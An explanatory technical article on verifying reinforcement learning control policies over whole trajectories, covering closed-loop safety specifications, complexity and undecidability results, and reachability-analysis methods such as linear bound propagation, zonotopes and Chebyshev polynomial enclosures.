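# Verifying reinforcement learning policies over whole trajectories, and why no standard benchmark exists for it

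## Single decisions, whole trajectories and what it means to verify them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A learning algorithm lets the software act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the software so that later attempts score higher. The result is a policy, a function that takes the observed state of a system and returns an action. Today that function is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in a situation that never came up in training. Running it many times helps, but the possible situations are effectively endless. Verification tries to establish how the policy will behave in all of them, by proof or by exhaustive computation, before anyone uses it to steer a car or an aircraft.

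*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which checks a single decision and ignores what happens next, from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and its environment over time. Step-wise tools are more mature. Multi-step verification requires far more computation and, according to the survey, still lacks standardized benchmarks.

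### The loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a car, a reactor or a pole balancing on a cart. A plant comes with a rule for how its state changes. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, study an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. Its state consists of two numbers, the distance from the centre line of the taxiway and the error in heading, and the action is a steering angle. Two short equations determine how both numbers change under a given steering angle. With *f* for the policy and *g* for the plant's rule, one step looks like this:

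a(t) = f(s(t)),  s(t+1) = g(s(t), a(t))

The policy and the plant form a closed loop. A steering command changes where the aircraft is a moment later, which changes what the policy observes, which changes the next command. The loop produces a trajectory from a starting state, which is the sequence s(0), a(0), s(1), a(1) and so on. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which a requirement must hold. A horizon of twenty seconds of taxiing contains 20 steps if the policy acts once per second and 200 if it acts ten times per second.

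The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on the earlier history. R is the reward, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Marzari and colleagues take S and A to be finite. An aircraft has infinitely many possible positions, so work on physical systems often replaces P with a next-state rule like *g* or a differential equation.

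The reward function R and discount factor γ are used for training. Verification also needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what trajectories must do. A high reward does not reliably show that a policy meets its specification. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) reports that in cart-pole, a standard task in which a policy moves a cart to keep the pole on top upright, many trained policies earn the perfect reward over the finite training horizon but become unstable when the simulation runs longer.

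### The two problem statements

A step-wise problem consists of the network *f*, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if f(x) is in Y for some x in X. Otherwise it is safe, but only in a limited sense, because the problem does not cover what happens after the action. Marzari and colleagues illustrate such a problem with a robot that can go forward, left or right and picks the action with the highest of three output values. When an obstacle is directly ahead, X contains the sensor reading for that situation and every reading within sensor noise of it. Y contains the outputs in which "forward" has the highest value.

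Papers in this literature differ on whether Y is the set of forbidden or allowed outputs, though both conventions express the same property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a widely used survey of step-wise methods, uses Y for the allowed outputs, so the property holds when every f(x) lies in Y.

A multi-step problem needs more. It takes the policy, the plant's rule *g*, a set X₀ of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a horizon. The loop is safe if no trajectory from X₀ ever enters the unsafe set:

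for every s(0) in X₀ and every t up to the horizon, s(t) is not unsafe

The horizon may be infinite. If the plant is partly random, or if other cars or gusts of wind act on it, one starting state leads to many trajectories, and the requirement must hold for every trajectory possible under the model. A weaker requirement only bounds the probability of a violation.

Safety can be defined equivalently with reachable sets. The reachable set at time t contains all the states the closed loop can be in at that time, from any allowed start, and the system is safe if none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states. The difficulty comes from applying the network repeatedly. The second state is g(s(1), f(s(1))), and s(1) is itself g(s(0), f(s(0))), so the network is applied twice, with the plant in between. By step 50 it has been applied fifty times. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use the common names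 "open-loop" for the step-wise problem and "closed-loop" for the multi-step one, and call the latter "often even more difficult".

An avoid specification requires only that the trajectory stay out of an unsafe set, so a parked car satisfies it. A reach specification requires that the trajectory enter a goal set at some time within the horizon. A reach-avoid specification combines the two, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes as eventually reaching region A while always avoiding region B. Specifications can also be more complex, for instance requiring that a robot visit two offices repeatedly and never enter the conference room while it is busy.

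A trajectory violates an avoid specification at the step when it enters the unsafe set, and nothing later can undo the violation. Failure to meet a reach specification shows up only when the horizon ends. *VESPA* (2026), a method that repairs a policy after a failed verification, has to trace the trajectory back much further for a missed goal, since the mistake may lie at any earlier step. If the horizon is infinite, no finite part of the trajectory can prove that the car will never take the exit, because it could still do so later.

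### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle and its policy must follow the rule "brake whenever the obstacle is within 5 m". When this rule is written as a step-wise problem, X contains every observation with a distance of 5 m or less, at any speed, and Y contains every output other than "brake". If a verifier proves that no input in X gives an output in Y, the policy obeys the rule in every state.

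The car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. The rule constrains the policy only within 5 m of an obstacle, and this policy holds its speed until then. A car at speed v with deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) bases the safety condition of its highway model on the same formula. The car brakes 5 m from the obstacle, as the proof guarantees, and hits it about 0.6 seconds later at roughly 7 m/s, even though every decision followed the rule.

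At 6 m/s the same policy is fine, because the car needs only 3.6 m to stop. A multi-step verdict therefore applies to an instance, meaning a particular combination of policy, plant, starting states and specification, rather than to the policy alone. A car that starts 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s will crash under any policy, so a "falsified" verdict on that state would not show a fault in the network. Prebet and colleagues exclude such states from their starting set for this reason.

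Under a better rule, a policy that acts at least once every T seconds and never speeds up must brake as soon as the distance is no more than v²/(2b) + vT, which is 11 m at 10 m/s with T = 0.1 s. Checking a network against this rule is still a step-wise problem, but the result now bears on the whole trajectory. However, someone first had to analyse the loop to derive the threshold from the physics of the car. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that step-wise analysis alone cannot justify the safety of a controlled system, because it ignores the feedback through the physics.

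The effect of a "brake" action depends on the plant. Prebet and colleagues worked with highway-env, a driving simulator in which the ready-made policies' "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s rather than setting the acceleration directly. A second controller then drove the car towards that target. If the car was going 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" would lower the target to 15 and the car would still accelerate. A step-wise proof that the network always outputs "brake" would hold even in this case.

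A policy can also fail a step-wise check and still be safe over whole trajectories, because a bad decision does no harm in a state the system never reaches. Suppose the network outputs "accelerate" when the obstacle is 3 m away and the car is doing 40 m/s. This violates the step-wise requirement, but it doesn't matter if every trajectory from the allowed starting states stays below 15 m/s. Teuber and colleagues therefore require good decisions only inside an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave as long as its controller follows the proven rules. They disregard what the network would do after a collision.

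Perception errors call for the same distinction. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) examined an emergency braking system that recognises obstacles with an image classifier. When their analysis found an image that the classifier got wrong, they checked whether the error could lead to a violation by the whole system, such as a collision, before counting it as a failure of the car.

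A count of a policy's bad decisions is a poor estimate of the number of crashes. Prebet and colleagues trained a network to follow another car, then examined the states from which braking could still prevent a collision. They listed every region of these states where the network's decision broke their safety condition, and there were 14,917. Simulated runs from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Even if every crash came from a different region, more than two thirds of the regions led to none. The runs don't show that those regions are safe, because each run tries only one behaviour of the car in front and the safety condition has to cover every behaviour the model permits.

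So a step-wise proof does not guarantee safety over time, and a policy can be safe over time without one unless someone chose X with the loop in mind.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verification tool can return three verdicts. "Verified" means the tool has proved that the specification holds for the whole instance. "Falsified" means it has found a counterexample, which anyone can check by replaying it. In a step-wise problem, the counterexample is a single input that produces an unsafe output. In a multi-step problem, it is a starting state, plus any disturbances along the way, that together produce a trajectory that breaks the specification. "Unknown" means the tool reached no conclusion.

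A method is sound if it never returns "verified" for a system that is unsafe in the model. Liu and colleagues define a method as complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

Many methods give up completeness for speed. They replace the exact reachable set with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one and may contain more. Suppose that, with a better policy, the car always stops between 0.3 m and 2 m short of the obstacle. A coarse calculation might only establish that it stops between 2.5 m short of the obstacle and 0.2 m past it. The calculated set then overlaps the unsafe states, so the method can't prove the policy safe, even though no trajectory ends in a crash and the overlap consists entirely of states that the approximation added.

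An "unknown" verdict is therefore not evidence of danger. It may reflect a real flaw that nobody has identified yet, a loose approximation, or a computation that ran out of time, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. This is easy to miss because definitions in the field differ. Under the definitions of Liu and colleagues, a sound but incomplete solver may return "violated" when only its over-approximation leaves the allowed set. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness more strictly, so that a sound method produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. The stricter definition is safer for the word "falsified", because an apparent violation without a genuine counterexample is then reported as "unknown".

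An "unknown" result is not evidence of safety either. Falsification searches for one violating trajectory, and as Manganaris and colleagues note, failing to find one does not guarantee safety. For example, the second network that Prebet and colleagues trained drove behind a hard-braking car in simulation from 1,000 starting states without a crash. Verification then found 11,059 regions with unsafe decisions, and simulations started from those regions ended in 8,713 crashes under hard braking.

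All three verdicts are about the model. If the real brakes are weaker than those in the model, even a correct proof does not apply to the real car.

Evidence about verifying policies over many steps comes from mathematical results on the problem's difficulty, worst-case calculations of reachable sets, certificates that cover unlimited time, model checking, and statistics on sampled trajectories. Case reports, competitions and surveys record how these approaches have performed on actual policies.

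## What theory proves about the difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. It has separate results for verifying a policy over one decision, over a fixed number of steps, and in a loop that runs without limit.

### One pass through the network

Most of these results concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check against linear constraints. But the number of patterns doubles with each added unit, from 1,024 for 10 units to about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128.

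Guy Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the step-wise problem is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both the inputs and the unsafe outputs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

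Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found gaps in the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the unsafe input itself as the short proof of a "yes", but an input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no limit on how many digits those numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU. Fixing the pattern turns the problem into a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The missing limit on the digits then follows from standard facts about linear programs.

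The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three true-or-false terms each, and the task is to find values that make at least one term true in every clause. A network can evaluate a clause with

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

which is 0 if all three terms are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n when every clause is satisfied. However, a network also accepts fractions, and three inputs of 1/3 produce a 1 although no term is true. The construction therefore has to force every input to be exactly 0 or 1. The function ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) can do this for a small ε, because between 0 and 1 it equals ε only at the two ends. Sälzer and Lange repaired the original proof's handling of such in-between values. They also showed that the problem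 stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness applies to finding a violation, which a single counterexample is enough to prove. A "verified" verdict has to cover every input, and in general no short proof of it is known.

Making the network narrow does not help much either. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, studied networks that take a single number between 0 and 1. The problem is solvable in polynomial time with one unit per layer and NP-complete with four. Widths of two and three remain open. The proof encodes the variables of a 3-SAT formula as base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. If the input is restricted to such codes, counting how many of them satisfy the output condition is #P-complete at width three. #P is the counting counterpart of NP, and its hardest problems are at least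 as hard as the NP-complete ones. This matters when the goal is an exact failure probability rather than a yes-or-no answer.

### A fixed number of steps

Suppose the plant is piecewise linear, meaning that its next-state rule consists of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the state space. The policy is a ReLU network, so it is piecewise linear too. For a horizon of T steps, a verifier can unroll the system by chaining T copies of the policy and the plant's rule into one large network that takes the starting state and returns the state after step T. Checking whether the state can be unsafe at step T is then a single-pass problem on this larger network, and repeating the check for every earlier step covers the whole horizon. The problem therefore remains decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

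The verification tool in *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) uses bounded model checking. It unrolls the policy k times, starting at k = 1 and increasing k, and passes each result to an ordinary network verifier. The verifier has to show that the policy's output satisfies the property at every step whenever the first state is an allowed start and each later state follows from the one before it.

The difficulty comes from the number of cases. In a policy with 128 ReLUs, each ReLU can be on or off at every step. Over 30 steps that gives 30 × 128 = 3,840 on/off settings, and 2³⁸⁴⁰, or about 10¹¹⁵⁶, possible patterns. A piecewise-linear plant adds more cases whenever the state could fall in more than one region.

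Most of these patterns can't occur from any starting state. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter limit for networks with few inputs. Up to a constant factor, a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units has at most n^(h·d) linear regions, which are sets of inputs that share one linear formula. For a policy with two hidden layers of 64 units, controlling a linear plant whose state is two numbers, the limit for one decision is about 64⁴, or 17 million regions. Unrolled over 30 steps, the network has 60 hidden layers and the limit is about 64¹²⁰, or 10²¹⁷. That is far below 10¹¹⁵⁶ but still too many to list. Because the horizon is in the exponent, doubling it squares the limit.

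Froese and colleagues prove that listing the regions one by one is essentially optimal in the worst case if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is the common assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time on some formulas. They also prove that with no limit on the number of layers, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. A plant with a small state therefore does not guarantee an easy problem over a long horizon.

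These proofs don't directly cover policies, because they allow every layer to have different weights, while an unrolled loop repeats the same ones. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) closes this gap, using a ReLU network with four units per layer whose four outputs become its next four inputs. The problem is to decide whether this loop can reach a target set within T steps. If T is written in unary, so that a horizon of 1,000 adds 1,000 to the input size, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for a single pass. If T is written in binary, a horizon of a million adds only 20 digits, and the problem is NEXP-complete. A NEXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only a conjecture.

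Many policies use smooth functions such as tanh instead of ReLUs, and many plants involve sines or products of variables. This makes exact answers harder to define and compute, so verifiers usually allow a small tolerance. Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-complete with this tolerance, even for networks with six units per layer that use tanh or other common smooth functions. This holds both for one pass through the network and for a fixed horizon whose full length counts toward the input size.

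### No limit on the number of steps

Many specifications have no time horizon, so unrolling the loop to check them never ends. For example, a car should not hit anything, however long it drives. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that no algorithm can verify such specifications for every closed loop, because a policy in a loop can execute any computer program. A verifier that was always right could therefore be used to decide whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

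The programs in the proof run on a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that can compute anything an ordinary one can. It has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (a counter at 0 stays at 0) or jump to another line if a counter is 0. The last line is STOP. Three numbers, the current line number and the values of the two counters, completely describe the machine's state at any moment.

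Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes these three numbers and returns their values after one instruction. For each line, a few units test whether it is the current one. For line 4, the test could be ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − 4) − ReLU(4 − p)), where p is the current line number. This gives 1 when p is 4 and 0 for every other whole number. The result activates the block that carries out the current line's instruction, while the other blocks return their inputs unchanged. The network then adds up the blocks' outputs and subtracts the extra copies of the input. Suppose a program has four instructions before STOP and the current one raises a counter from 7 to 8. The four blocks return 8, 7, 7 and 7, which add up to 29, and subtracting 3 × 7 leaves 8.

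The plant copies the action into the state, so g(s, a) = a. The loop starts at (0, 0, 0), and the unsafe set contains every state in which the current line is STOP. Each pass through the loop executes one instruction, so the trajectory enters the unsafe set if and only if the program stops.

The network in Schilling and Zimmermann's undecidability proof has whole-number weights and only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, although the layers get wider as the program it simulates gets longer. The system has only one starting state. Another version uses a single hidden layer but needs more inputs and seven turns of the loop per instruction. Researchers already knew that a sufficiently complicated plant makes the problem undecidable even without a controller, and similar proofs for recurrent networks date from the 1990s. Schilling and Zimmermann call the value of their construction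 mainly pedagogical. It shows that simplifying the plant can't make the general problem decidable, because the network alone is enough to make it undecidable.

The counters in this proof can grow forever, while a real plant stays within limits, but reachability without a time limit is also undecidable for bounded loops. Bournez and colleagues constructed such a loop from four numbers that stay between 0 and 1, with the program's memory stored in the digits of two of them. The fourth number is there because practical verification tasks start from a whole box of states, most of which do not encode any valid memory. It starts at 0 and rises permanently as soon as the loop reads an invalid digit, and the target set contains only states in which it is still 0.

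Both constructions depend on unlimited precision. If a computer stores three state variables in 32 bits each, the loop has at most 2⁹⁶ states, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A deterministic loop must eventually repeat a state, so the problem is decidable in principle, but following a trajectory until it repeats could take too long to be practical.

Because the problem is undecidable, any verification tool that is sound and never raises a false alarm must return "unknown" or run forever on some instances. Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem is semi-decidable for plants that a finite automaton can describe by reading the digits of the numbers involved. These include plants that switch between several linear rules, a form that can express adaptive cruise control. An algorithm can check whether a violation is possible after 0 steps, then after 1, then after 2, and so on, so it eventually finds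 a violation if there is one. If the loop is safe, the search runs forever, and the user can never tell that it will.

Proving safety for unlimited time therefore requires a method other than longer unrolling, such as a certificate or k-induction. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses k-induction, which first proves that the loop is safe for its first k steps, and then that any k safe steps in a row lead to another safe step. Such arguments can decide whether particular loops are safe, but no collection of them can do so for every loop.

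### Small chances over many steps

A policy with a low probability of failure at each step can still have a high probability of failure over a whole trajectory, so low per-step risk is a poor substitute when an exact proof is out of reach. Suppose the chance of being in the unsafe set is 0.001 at every step. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them safely would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the policy would fail with a probability of about 0.63.

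Steps in a closed loop are not independent, because each state depends on the previous one. The union bound still applies, so the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. For 1,000 steps with a failure probability of 0.001 each, that sum is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

If a policy has a 0.1% chance of being in the unsafe set at each of 1,000 steps, the chance that it enters the unsafe set at some point in the trajectory could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if the same thousandth of starting states leads to failure at every step, and 100% if a different thousandth fails at each step. For the union bound to guarantee a total of at most 1%, the chance per step must be at most 0.001%.

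The 63% figure is an upper limit even without assuming independence, but only if the chance of failure is at most 0.001 at every step, whatever happened before. A step-wise analysis usually proves much less. It typically gives an average failure rate over a set of inputs chosen in advance, but the policy's own actions determine which states it meets. A policy that errs on 0.1% of all inputs could steer into the region where it errs.

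A policy can also fail over many steps without making a conspicuous mistake at any one of them. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust to small disturbances at every step and still violate safety because errors compound. If the control loop doubles a deviation at each step, 1 mm becomes about 16 m after 14 steps, whereas a loop that halves it soon makes it negligible. Whether deviations grow or shrink depends on both the policy and the system it controls.

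### Worst cases and trained policies

The hardness results above apply to classes of problems. They rule out an algorithm that is fast, or always right, on every instance in the class, but they don't show that any particular policy is hard to verify. For one fixed instance the answer is yes or no, and the difficulty is finding out which. The hard instances in the proofs are also constructed deliberately, for example to simulate a counter machine, which nobody trains a policy to do. Bournez and colleagues say that their worst-case analysis does not explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

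Some restrictions do make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange show that with a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, the single-pass problem is solvable in polynomial time. In practice, the difficulty depends on the number of unstable units, which are on for some inputs in the set under study and off for others. If 3,800 of the 3,840 units in the unrolled policy above were stable, the other 40 would allow at most 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², on/off patterns. A good solver can often rule out most of those without examining each one. This advantage tends to shrink over a long horizon, because the sets of states a verifier works with often widen from step to step and more units become unstable.

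A loop that never magnifies differences between states may also be easier to verify. The construction by Bournez and colleagues multiplies one of its numbers by 4 whenever it moves along the program's memory, so that it can read the next digit. They believe that without this magnification, the problem over a limited number of steps would no longer be NEXP-complete, but they have not proved it. Control engineers usually want loops that damp out deviations, so a proof would cover many practical systems.

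*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) presents a theorem that counts against the hope that hard instances depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which training would never produce. In the theorem, an adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and random noise of about 0.0005 then shifts every weight. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way, all NP problems would have fast randomized algorithms, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The proof uses networks in which the gap between "safe" and "unsafe" grows as fast as the combined effect of the noise, so the noise almost never changes the answer. The paper is a single-author technical report that acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text,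 so it deserves an independent check.

Even if the theorem holds, it covers only one pass through a network that an adversary chose. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the theorem does not carry over directly to loops. The counter machine relies on exact whole numbers, and noise in its weights would corrupt the counters after enough steps. Experiments are needed to determine how hard trained policies are to verify over many steps. The proofs suggest recording each instance's horizon, its number of unstable units and how strongly the loop magnifies small differences.

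## Worst-case bounds from following sets of states

While a simulation follows one state through the closed loop, reachability analysis follows a whole set of states. At each step it computes an over-approximation of the reachable set, so it can prove a policy safe over a fixed horizon without solving the problem exactly.

### One step for a whole set

The calculation begins with a set containing every allowed starting state. The tool bounds the actions the policy can output anywhere in this set. It then applies the plant's rule to the states and actions, encloses the result in a shape that is easy to store, such as a box, and compares that shape with the specification. The next step starts from this enclosure.

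*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short proof by induction that such a procedure is sound. The first set contains all starting states. If the set for step t contains every state the loop can be in at step t, and each operation keeps every possible successor, then the set for step t+1 contains every state the loop can be in at step t+1. A crude enclosure therefore makes the procedure return "verified" less often, but never makes that result wrong.

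A tool verifies an avoid specification by checking that every set stays clear of the unsafe states, and a reach specification by checking that at least one set lies entirely inside the goal. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses this reach test, which is stricter than the paper's specification. The specification lets different trajectories reach the goal at different steps, while the test requires them all to be in the goal at the same step. If either test fails, the result is "unknown" unless the tool also finds a trajectory that violates the specification, usually by simulation.

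### Lost dependency and wrapping

Consider a plant with one state variable and a very simple policy:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u(t),  u(t) = −x(t)

Substituting the policy into the plant gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the state halves at every step. If the state starts in [−1, 1], its true range after ten steps is about ±0.001.

Now suppose a tool handles the policy and the plant separately, using intervals. For x between −1 and 1, the policy outputs some u between −1 and 1. The plant adds 0.5u, which is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the calculated range for the next state is [−1.5, 1.5]. Reaching the upper end would require x = 1 and u = 1 together, but the policy outputs −1 when x is 1. The tool misses this because the interval for u doesn't record which x produced each u. This error recurs at every step, so the range grows by a factor of 1.5 each time and reaches about ±57.7 after ten steps. If the specification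 is that the state stays within ±2, the tool cannot prove this beyond the first step, because its range at step two is ±2.25.

This dependency error affected real tools. According to Manganaris and colleagues, several early approaches that computed bounds for the network and passed them to a separate tool for the plant often had large over-approximation errors.

Wrapping error comes from the shape of the enclosure. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45° per step, and the set of possible states starts as an upright square. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates that whole box, including the corners outside the true set, so the next box is larger again by the same factor. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not changed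 size. This error arises even if the tool computes the policy's output exactly. It is common with vehicles, because a change of heading turns the set of possible positions.

Both errors compound because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, so a method that works well for five steps can be useless for fifty.

### Bounding the action as a function of the state

Linear bound propagation reduces the dependency error by bounding the action with linear functions of the state instead of two fixed numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a widely used verifier does this. The verifier represents a function as a computation graph made of simple operations, such as adding, multiplying or applying a ReLU. One of the paper's examples is f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3.

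For x between 0 and 1, the input of the ReLU runs from −1 to 1, so the unit is off for some x and on for others. A straight line between the two ends of its graph lies above the kink at 0 and gives the upper bound f(x) ≤ x + 3. For the lower bound, the verifier can use f(x) ≥ 3, f(x) ≥ 2x + 2 or a line with a slope in between, and it searches for the slope that gives the best final result. Adding and multiplying by constants need no approximation. Repeating this for every unit produces one linear function below the policy's output and one above it.

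In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) applied such bounds to the closed loop. They point out that some earlier methods applied the policy's most extreme actions at every state, the mistake in the interval example. Their method inserts the linear bounds on the policy into the plant's equations before computing the largest and smallest next state. For a linear plant this is a linear program, and for simple starting sets a formula gives the answer directly.

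Suppose the policy in the example is a network that only approximates u = −x, and the linear bounds place its output between −x − 0.1 and −x + 0.1. The next state then lies between 0.5x − 0.05 and 0.5x + 0.05. The table compares how far from 0 the state could be according to each calculation.

| Step | Truth for u = −x | Separate intervals for u = −x | Linear bounds with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
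| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.101 |

The linear bounds level off near 0.1 because the loop shrinks old errors faster than the approximation adds new ones. In practice the margin usually shrinks too, since the kinks have less effect over a smaller set.

In their main comparison, Everett and colleagues report bounds five times tighter than those of Reach-SDP, the best earlier method, in 150 times less computation time. The conference version, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), reports a tenfold improvement in half the time on a double integrator, a system in which a policy with two hidden layers of five units sets the acceleration of a moving point. However, the new method split the starting set into 16 cells in this test, while Reach-SDP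 used it whole. When both methods split the set, their bounds were about equally tight. The gain in tightness therefore came from splitting, which linear bounds made fast enough to be practical.

### Bounded disturbances

The same calculation includes wind, friction and sensor noise as extra sets. Everett and colleagues assume that each disturbance stays within known limits but make no assumption about its distribution within them. Noise in the controlled system widens the next set of states by its worst possible value in each direction. Sensor noise widens the set of observations that the policy might receive, and therefore the range of actions it might take.

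If a disturbance of up to 0.05 acts on the example at every step, the exact policy u = −x no longer brings the state to 0. The true range settles at ±0.1, the same as with the imprecise network above. A loop that magnified deviations would magnify the disturbances too, and the range would keep growing.

A proof of this kind covers every sequence of disturbances within the limits, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the policy. It does not show how likely the bad sequences are. It also can't handle normally distributed disturbances directly, because they have no maximum size, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

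### Shapes that fit better than boxes

A zonotope is the set of points given by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In the interval example, the state is x = α, with α between −1 and 1, and the action is u = −α. Because both use the same α, x + 0.5u = 0.5α, and the range halves as it should. Zonotopes also solve the rotation problem, because rotating the generators rotates the set exactly.

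However, approximation errors from the network and the plant add new generators to the zonotope at each step. Tools periodically merge some generators to keep the calculation manageable, which brings back part of the error that the zonotope was meant to avoid.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the factors, so they can describe curved sets. For example, the pair (α, α²) traces a piece of a parabola. A polynomial plant maps such a set exactly to another polynomial zonotope. Xie and Alanwar show that no polynomial zonotope of any degree can exactly represent the curve of the sigmoid, a common function in neural networks, so a tool has to replace the sigmoid with a polynomial and add a bound on the difference.

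Taylor models have a similar form, consisting of a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. Tools also use them to enclose the motion of a continuous-time plant between control steps. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms for 2 variables, 1,820 for 12, and about 1.3 million for 72. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, therefore keep only the linear terms and a limited set of products with time. The number of stored values then grows with the square of the number of state variables, and the calculation runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). Their robotics experiments go up to 72 dimensions. They acknowledge that error can still accumulate from step to step over long horizons.

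Xie and Alanwar identified a different weakness: Taylor polynomials are most accurate around a single point, but a verifier needs accuracy across the whole set. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is finite on the real line but becomes infinite at the complex numbers ±iπ, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only for x within a distance π of 0. On the interval [−4, 4], the Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by up to 3.46, even though the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, and higher degrees make the error worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the function over the whole interval, is wrong by at most 0.00044.

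This difference shrinks in a closed loop. Xie and Alanwar enlarged the starting set until each method failed. On a pendulum and two kinds of damped oscillator, the widest starting set that worked with Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4 was 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the widest that worked with Taylor polynomials. On TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating actuator stabilises a cart, the ratio was 1.34 with one neural network policy and 1.67 with another. At the much smaller starting sets of the published benchmarks, the two methods' results agreed to eight digits.

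Wrapping explains part of the result, because both methods store their error terms in an axis-aligned box at each step, and beyond a certain width this box limits them equally. The result also depends on the quality of the comparison method. In an earlier round of experiments the closed-loop ratios were 1.33 to 1.38, but they fell to 1.09 to 1.22 after Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor method tighter error bounds. They reported this change, and they found no violations when they checked every certified set against simulated trajectories.

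### Splitting the set

A tool can also cut the starting set into cells and follow each cell separately. Over a small enough cell, a ReLU is always on or always off and a curved function is almost straight. In the example f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, a cut at x = 0.5 makes the linear bounds exact on both sides.

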